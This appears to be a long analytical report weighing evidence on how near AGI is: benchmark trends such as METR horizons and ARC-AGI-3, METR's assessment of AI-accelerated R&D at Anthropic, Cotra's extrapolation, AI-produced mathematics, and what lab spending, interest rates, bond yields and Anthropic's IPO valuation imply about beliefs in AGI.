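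Another criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike real work, and adding more and longer tasks wouldn't answer it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program can score every task, that agents don't have to deal with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. METR acknowledges the differences from real work. Lee adds that workers often have to figure out what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

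The length of the horizon depends on whose time is used to measure it. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A task at the edge of a 12-hour horizon might take such an expert little more than an hour.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on a single set of tasks, but Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses more than one. GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and by about 14 points a year from o1 to Astra.

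That speedup is real, but most of it seems to date from 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, at about 14 points a year. The index therefore doesn't support the claim that AI progress doubled in speed during 2026.

Data that OpenAI published in late November suggests that the source of progress did change. It measures how well the company's models predict text after pre-training, before any later training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that by this measure GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The large gains of those years came mostly from later stages of training. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that this pattern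 is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading AI model scored as high as 1%.

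On September 3, the day OpenAI launched Astra, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on another. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other lets a company use its own tools, and Astra's run used OpenAI's features for managing context, the text a model can take into account at one time. This matters in a long game because a model that loses track of what it has already tried will repeat its mistakes.

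Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra with the right software, much as people use notebooks and calculators. But the 37-point gap shows that Astra needed help to keep track of its own experience, even in simple games.

Either score is a huge improvement on March. The scores show that language models can handle new situations, at least in small games with a definite goal, so critics can no longer cite the test as proof that they can't. Winning those games doesn't show that Astra can run a project, keep learning for months or do most jobs.

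### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Astra's scores describe what a model can do, but they don't show whether models are speeding up the development of their successors. The best outside evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees from August 12 to October 29, 2026.

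METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR had access to their scores, which make it hard to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue this.

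METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Its current pace would then be about 1.7 times what it would be without AI.

METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration in AI progress, so bigger training budgets may explain less of that progress than they seem to. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be true if the extra money went to things other than training runs, such as experiments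 and staff, but they conflict over how much AI itself contributed to the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

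That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a company with an interest in appearing to lead chose what the public could see. Anthropic also chose its evaluator, METR, though METR was free to say that the redactions affected its most important evidence. METR also published reasons to doubt its estimate of the acceleration. The estimate may be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, and it may be too low because some growth rates rose again recently.

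Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals after a slow start, which is a serious possibility. It would explain how Anthropic could double its pace while the best score across all companies kept rising by about 14 points a year. If AI research tools caused the acceleration, other companies with similar tools should soon speed up too.

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. This is less of a contradiction than it appears, because Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the estimate rose as data from newer models came in. Anthropic's policy also sets a stricter test, comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work rather than with an average. METR's interval also includes values below two.

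METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about an earlier period. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time of its S-1, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

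### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Training compute produces only part of the progress, so if it keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. Where *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from compute,

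required speedup in methods = (2 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast if the share is one-third, and three times as fast if it is one-half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Speeding up discovery two to three times through labor alone would then require four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that the total increase needed is roughly tenfold, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day.

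Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The match is only weak evidence for Cotra's argument, because the numbers come partly from informal polls and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tripled their speed at the median but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

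Cotra's figure is also very sensitive to her assumptions. If compute accounts for 59% of normal progress, as implied by the common estimate of efficiency gains and fivefold growth in compute, the doubling would take about 12 times the labor. If labor matters less than experiments, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, even the 2.5-fold speedup in methods would take 21 times the labor. The more labor is required, the less likely it is that AI caused the doubling, so these higher figures are as much a reason to doubt that it did as to believe in enormous productivity gains.

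If this acceleration compounds, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's argument works only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose each big improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes a year. If later improvements are no harder to find, they take six months, three months and so on, and progress explodes. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, each one still takes a year.

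METR saw no bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, so it has little confidence in that finding. It also heard that AI mainly assists researchers and contributes little on its own. AI can make researchers much faster and still leave them decisions that only people make well. Those decisions take up a larger share of the time as the rest of the work speeds up. If people still had to do 10% of the original work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good AI became at the other 90%.

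An explosion is still possible, but these objections make a date within a year much less certain than the doubling. The extrapolation is based on one year of data from one company and assumes that a trend with a wide error range will keep getting steeper.

### AI in real work

Research and software development offer a check on the benchmarks, because the results have to be useful to someone.

Anthropic's employees merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found much smaller effects on finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%,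 and downloads didn't rise to match.

If Anthropic's output responded to extra code in the same proportion as those releases did, eight times the code would yield about 1.7 times the output. That is close to the speedup implied by METR's findings and far below the employees' figure of 12 times. The comparison is rough, since a research lab is not a typical software company.

Research is harder to automate than coding. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step of a project without producing research that experts accept.

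METR found a similar weakness in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, at an estimated $2,500 for each further 1% gain. METR let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same problem. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At their full budgets, they cost more per 1% gain than people did. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but many were unoriginal. Newer models, such as Astra and Opus 5.5, may do better.

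OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has the most detailed published data on AI in everyday research. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. The bottom two rows of this table are estimates made by fitting the type of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
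| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (estimated) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success (estimated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimates are crude, especially at 80% success, which lies well outside the range of the data. They still help explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The length of tasks they could complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but the length they could complete 80% of the time hardly changed.

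Naam focuses on the 80% level. After adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he also gets about 16 minutes, and he gets nine minutes from similar Google data. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. He concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

He is right that the benchmarks don't describe OpenAI's daily work. Some of the gap is a difference in units, though, because OpenAI's researchers already know their own systems, while METR's programmers start without that kind of knowledge. If experts are ten times faster, the remaining gap is about a factor of three. The remaining failures may also come partly from incomplete requests. A better model can't complete a task when the researcher has left out something it needs to know, but a good colleague would usually ask for it.

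Performance also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers still find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

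Agents that fail at half of all half-day tasks can still be worth that much, because a researcher can start many at once and discard the failures. The willingness to pay shows that AI is a powerful tool for AI research, but not that it could do the research alone.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the field where AI comes closest to producing original results, and where the claims have been largest. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result by an unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a famous open problem. On October 6, it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include work related to the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem.

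Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write a proof as code and a small program checks every step. A complete Lean proof is very strong evidence that a result is correct, because people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says and that the proof adds no assumptions. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The total of 722 therefore includes some results that anyone can check by computer and others that still need expert readers.

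The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic researcher and Claude needs the same scrutiny. It prompted Musk's announcement of superintelligence in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Lean's main library already contains a formal statement of it, so a full Lean proof would be quick to test. An ordinary written proof could take specialists months or years to check. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers found a gap that took him about a year to repair.

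An announced proof is not enough reason to treat the problem as solved. Before the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its $1 million prize, the proof must be published, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A proof announced in November 2026 cannot meet those conditions before late 2028.

If the proof holds, it will be one of the great achievements in mathematics, and it will be very hard to argue that AI only recombines what people already know. It would still matter how much of the work Claude did, since a researcher who chose the approach and noticed the dead ends would have supplied much of the judgment. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so success there is weak evidence that AI can do work that is harder to check.

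### Nearness to AGI under each definition

Current systems come closest to meeting Brockman's definition of AGI, which covers almost any intellectual task on a computer and allows for uneven quality. Astra can solve nearly all of a set of unfamiliar games with the right software, and OpenAI's agents complete almost half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. But Brockman also requires a high minimum level of ability, and a 25% success rate on one common kind of programming doesn't meet that requirement. AGI in this sense may be very near if it only has to handle jobs of an hour or two, but there is no reliable measurement for projects that take weeks.

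OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The tests mainly cover software, mathematics and research, and leave out physical work and most jobs that involve dealing with people. Even in software, where AI is strongest, the number of releases has risen much less than the amount of code written. So the tests don't show that any system meets the charter's definition, and they cover too little of the economy to show how far current systems are from meeting it.

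Amodei's "country of geniuses" would require AI that matches top experts in many fields and needs little supervision. The results in mathematics, if they hold up, suggest that AI has reached this level there. The rejected research papers and METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers suggest that it has not yet done so in AI research. That gap matters because advances in AI research would speed up progress in all the other fields.

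The evidence is weakest by Hassabis's standard, which requires consistent ability across everything a human mind can do, including continual learning. METR's tasks don't test whether a model gets better at its job over six months. ARC-AGI-3 does test learning, but only within a game, and Astra needed special software to do it well. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be impressive evidence of originality, but it would still answer a question that a person asked, whereas Einstein's work in 1905 changed which questions physicists were asking.

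None of these tests directly shows whether a system meets the definitions of AGI that depend on money. An agent's app could reach Huang's billion-dollar mark because of good timing, and whether an AI system earns $100 billion in profits depends on prices and competition as well as ability.

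## What heavy spending reveals about belief in AGI

AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform, and their spending may reveal what they think. Economists call an action a costly signal when it would be much more expensive for someone bluffing than for someone sincere. Anyone can say that AGI is near, but a company that signs contracts for computing capacity it will need only if AGI arrives will lose a lot of money if it doesn't, so the contracts are better evidence of the company's beliefs than its statements are.

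The argument that heavy spending shows belief in AGI assumes that a company that doubted AGI would spend much less. It might spend just as much if the potential payoff is large enough to justify a small chance of success, if the data centers pay for themselves without AGI, or if other people bear the losses.

### How much confidence the spending requires

As an illustration, suppose a company spends $500 billion on data centers that will earn $10 trillion if AGI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. The company breaks even when

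chance of AGI × $10 trillion = $500 billion,

which is a chance of 5%. If it put the chance at 10%, it would expect to get back $1 trillion, twice what it spent, while still thinking that AGI probably won't arrive. So a bet like this doesn't show confidence. With a payoff of only $1 trillion, the break-even chance would be 50%. An executive who promises investors an enormous payoff therefore lowers the confidence that the spending implies.

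Real data centers would be worth something even without AGI. If the company could recover $400 billion from ordinary customers, the chance of AGI it needs to break even would fall to about 1%.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much growth would justify the actual spending. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $155 billion in 2022, and the paper estimates that it will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. Its model assumes that the equipment a company wants is proportional to productivity in the AI sector, and that companies keep investing until the last dollar only breaks even. Working backwards from the 2027 budgets, the paper estimates that the sector's productivity would have to jump about 2.7-fold to make them worthwhile.

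That jump alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or a little over one point a year. This would be a major boom; the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated AI's effects task by task, expected productivity to gain only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. But the added growth would still be far below the 10% to 20% a year that Amodei told Patel powerful AI may bring. Companies could therefore justify their 2027 budgets without expecting AGI.

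Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios that add up to 58 percentage points by 2030. These rely on the industry's own forecasts and on an assumed 50% yearly chance of further jumps, so they aren't independent evidence for those forecasts. The method also assumes that companies invest sensibly, so if the 2027 budgets are a mistake, Wachter and Wachter are wrong to infer a boom from them.

### Whose money is at risk

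Amazon and Alphabet can survive a bad investment in data centers because their other businesses make large profits. Shareholders in a less secure company can lose no more than they invested, which can make a bet attractive to them even if it would lose money on average.

Suppose shareholders put $10 billion into a company, which borrows another $40 billion. It spends all $50 billion on a project with a 25% chance of returning $150 billion and a 75% chance of returning nothing. The project returns $37.5 billion on average, a loss of $12.5 billion. But if it succeeds, the shareholders keep $110 billion after repaying the loan, ignoring interest. They therefore get back an average of $27.5 billion for their $10 billion, and the lenders bear the loss.

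Anthropic has relied mainly on shareholders for funding so far, although Amodei told CNBC that he would like to borrow at some point, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It has nearly $900 billion in compute commitments, several times the cash it holds. If demand collapsed, Anthropic couldn't pay for all that capacity, and its suppliers would share the losses.

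Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the price of its November 2026 share sale. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares in that sale, worth roughly $2 billion, based on the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That suggests they think the company will do well, though insiders usually face limits on selling for some months after a listing. It is weaker evidence that they expect AGI, because the shares could rise a great deal without it.

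Amodei's history is better evidence that he is sincere. He wrote down his hypothesis about compute in 2017, years before he had a company to finance. He told Patel that when he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, he thought it had about a 50% chance of working.

### Whether belief is evidence of truth

Even if heavy spending showed that executives sincerely believe AGI is near, they could be wrong. How much the spending should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely companies would be to spend this much if AGI weren't near.

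As a second illustration, suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI is near. They think that companies would spend this heavily with 90% probability if it is near and 60% if it isn't. Out of 100 possible worlds:

- AGI is near in 20, and companies spend heavily in 18 of those.
- AGI is not near in 80, and companies spend heavily in 48 of those.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and that companies would have a 90% chance of spending heavily if it were near and a 60% chance if it weren't. In 100 such cases, companies would spend heavily in 66, and AGI would be near in 18 of those, so seeing the spending raises the person's estimate only from 20% to about 27%. If companies had just a 10% chance of spending this much when AGI wasn't near, the estimate would rise to 69%.

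The true probabilities are unknown, but there are good reasons to think the lower one is closer to 60% than to 10%. Companies have customers who want more capacity now, and no company wants to fall behind its rivals. People who considered AGI a fantasy didn't found companies to build it, so believers would be running these companies whether or not they were right. And when companies compete for scarce chips, the highest bidder is often the one that most overestimates the payoff.

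Amodei has suggested that some of his rivals spend carelessly, telling Patel he gets the impression that they "have not written down the spreadsheet" and are doing things because they sound cool. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasts Amodei's approach with that of companies such as Amazon, which planned $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. Amodei has an interest in making his rivals look reckless, but if he is right, their budgets are weak evidence of a considered forecast.

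During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, the companies that laid fiber-optic cable were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but many went bankrupt because the revenue came too late. Investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter, who put AI investment at 2.4% in 2026.

Executives have inside information, which is the best reason to take their beliefs about AGI seriously. But METR's investigation of Anthropic is better evidence than anything outsiders could infer from a company's budget.

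### Why Anthropic doesn't buy more compute

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if a country of geniuses in a data center was one to three years away. People earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, so AI that could do the work of Nobel Prize winners would be worth trillions. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute to run such a system. On this view, Anthropic's restraint suggests that Amodei doesn't fully believe his own forecast.

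Amodei replied that the revenue will arrive later than the technology. He gave roughly even odds that the country of geniuses would exist within one to two years, or perhaps one to three. The trillions in revenue might follow a year or two later, or possibly as many as five, because businesses take time to adopt new tools and new drugs need trials and factories. But a company has to reserve data centers a year or two in advance.

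By early 2026, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. If Anthropic expected that growth to continue, it could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to start at the end of 2027. The table shows, in billions of dollars of annual revenue, how small errors would have affected that plan.

| Growth in revenue | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
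|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year, as planned | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 times a year | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| 10 times a year, but a year late | 10 | 10 | 100 |

If Anthropic planned for revenue to grow tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, revenue would be half the planned amount after one year and a quarter after two. Anthropic would then owe $1 trillion a year while earning $250 billion. If tenfold growth started a year late, it would earn only $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would mean bankruptcy, and that a purchase on this scale would be a $5 trillion commitment because it would run for five years.

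Anthropic's later results support his caution. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by about 4.7 in a year. If that pace continued, annualized revenue would reach about $100 billion in the last quarter of 2026, as in the plan, but only about $465 billion in the last quarter of 2027. Caution also left Anthropic short of capacity, so it had to pay extra for short-term supply.

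Patel reasonably replied that slow adoption wouldn't hold back real geniuses, because they could start their own companies or speed up AI research instead of waiting for customers. Amodei said that extra research compute brings diminishing returns, and that the world can't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027 anyway. He expects the industry to add about 300 GW of capacity in 2029 if its yearly additions keep tripling, starting from 10–15 GW in 2026. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, close to what Patel thinks AGI would justify. But most of that capacity is only projected, so it can't show what the companies are willing to risk today.

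Amodei's reply shows that his position is consistent. Someone can sincerely think that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and still refuse a purchase that would destroy their company if AGI arrived in 2029 instead. But he also narrows his claim. He forecasts that powerful AI will exist, with even odds for the early dates, but does not promise that the economy will change soon afterwards.

Patel remarked that someone who expects AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars of value could also hold this view. Amodei rejected that, saying it was hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030, which is a testable prediction.

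The reply also weakens the idea that spending is a costly signal. If a believer buys only as much compute as expected revenue can support, a doubter with the same customers and the same sales forecast would buy about as much. Losses aren't a clear sign of conviction either, because they can come from overestimating demand. In Amodei's simplified example, a company pays $100 billion for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than the company predicted, more of the compute goes to research and the company may lose money.

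### What interest rates imply about AGI

Most bond investors have no AI company to promote, so economists have looked for signs of AGI in bond prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. The basic formula is

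real interest rate = impatience + (sensitivity × growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later. Sensitivity is how strongly they try to smooth their consumption over time. With impatience at 1%, sensitivity at one and no risk of extinction, *AGI and the EMH* gives a real interest rate of 3% for growth of 2% a year and 31% for growth of 30%. This earlier post, which made the same argument, also reports that real rates in its data had never gone above 5%.

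Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada to test the link between growth and interest rates. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth. They found similar results in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Share prices are harder to interpret, because prosperity might raise them and extinction would make them worthless.

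The 30-year real interest rate in the US rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% at the end of March 2026, when Beckworth (2026) interviewed Halperin for *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. Halperin said the rate was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He concluded that markets were not confidently predicting 30% growth within the next five, ten or perhaps even 20 years. He also said that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

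The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. The effect is much smaller if they consider it only possible. In the same simple model, a payment 30 years from now is worth almost nothing to people who will by then be either extremely rich or dead. If investors give such an outcome a probability *p*, the price of a 30-year bond falls by about the fraction *p*, and its yearly interest rate rises by −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 30.

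| Chance of explosive growth or extinction | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

The 1.15-point rise in interest rates since 2022 would match a chance of just under 30% if AI were the only cause. AI almost certainly isn't the only cause, since Halperin attributes the rise mainly to monetary policy, along with heavy borrowing by AI companies. The table shows that interest rates are good evidence against near-certainty but poor evidence against a moderate chance.

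There are also objections to the model itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new kinds of goods, for example, people may want to save to buy them later. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a more direct challenge by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who depend on wages expect to do worse and buy safe bonds. Wachter and Wachter also find that uncertainty about AI holds rates down. In their model, long-run growth of about 7% a year raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point.

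The definition of AGI matters here too. Chow and colleagues consider AI that raises growth above 30% a year or causes extinction. AI that could do most computer work, but with uneven quality, might be AGI by Brockman's definition and have a far smaller effect. Bond investors could expect that kind of AGI in 2028 without that expectation showing up in interest rates.

### Bond yields when new models come out

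The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look instead at how rates change around the release of new models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

1. They record daily changes in the yields on US government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-protected. A bond's yield is the yearly return it offers at its current price.
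2. They add up the changes from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and do the same for 30 days. A regression separates releases that come close together.
3. They repeat the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, to see how often chance alone produces changes as large.

Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a change this extreme about 4% of the time for the 15-day window and 13% for the 30-day window. A stricter test, which shifts the bond data in time relative to the release dates, gives 8% and 15%. The evidence is therefore moderately strong for the short window and weak for the long one.

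Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. Forecasters moved their expected date for AGI earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell around the encouraging releases, and in the short window, a drop that large would occur around random dates only 0.7% of the time. Yields didn't change significantly around the disappointing releases. The pattern held after controlling for other economic news, and dropping any three releases didn't reverse it.

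By the simple formula, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) presented an earlier version of the study and answered "No". But this interpretation implies that investors cut their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points with each release, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases, mainly in response to good news about AI. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

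Other explanations fit better with good news:

- As in Maresca's model, AI may make wage earners worse off and more eager for safe bonds.
- AI may enrich wealthy households, which save more of their money and push rates down.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen.

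None of these explains why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds another complication by finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their study suggests that bond investors react to AI news, but it can't show whether they expect AGI soon, because the fall in yields around AI model releases fits both pessimism and optimism about growth. Oddly, Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently around the releases than around random dates. If the releases changed investors' view of the whole economy, they should also have changed investors' view of the leading chip supplier.

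### How investors priced Anthropic

Anthropic's shares are a more direct measure of what investors expect from a leading AI company. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, a valuation of about $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Enthusiasm for AI stocks had been cooling for weeks, during which Jensen Huang left as chief executive of Nvidia.

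At the closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. Investors who pay that much expect a lot of growth, but not necessarily AGI. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year for five years, and a mature company is worth 20 times its yearly profit. Anthropic would then have to be worth about $2.8 trillion in 2031, which requires a profit of about $140 billion a year. An even chance of earning $280 billion a year or nothing would justify the same price. We therefore can't tell from the price whether investors expect an ordinary giant company or are betting on something much bigger.

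The group that set the price was also limited. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares and set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX told The Korea Times that some buyers may simply not have wanted to miss a rare opportunity, even though long-term profits were uncertain.

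### The fundraising motive and circular deals

Executives who need money from investors have a reason to talk up AGI. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei called the arrival of machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history", according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). He had a reason to say this whether or not he believed it, so the remark doesn't show whether he did.

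Critics also argue that some of the spending is circular. A supplier invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. Both companies look more successful, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of the chipmaker's chips. If those chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect spent $4 billion to get $10 billion of shares. Unless it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash, it has risked much less than $10 billion, and its investment shows less confidence in the AI company than a $10 billion risk would.

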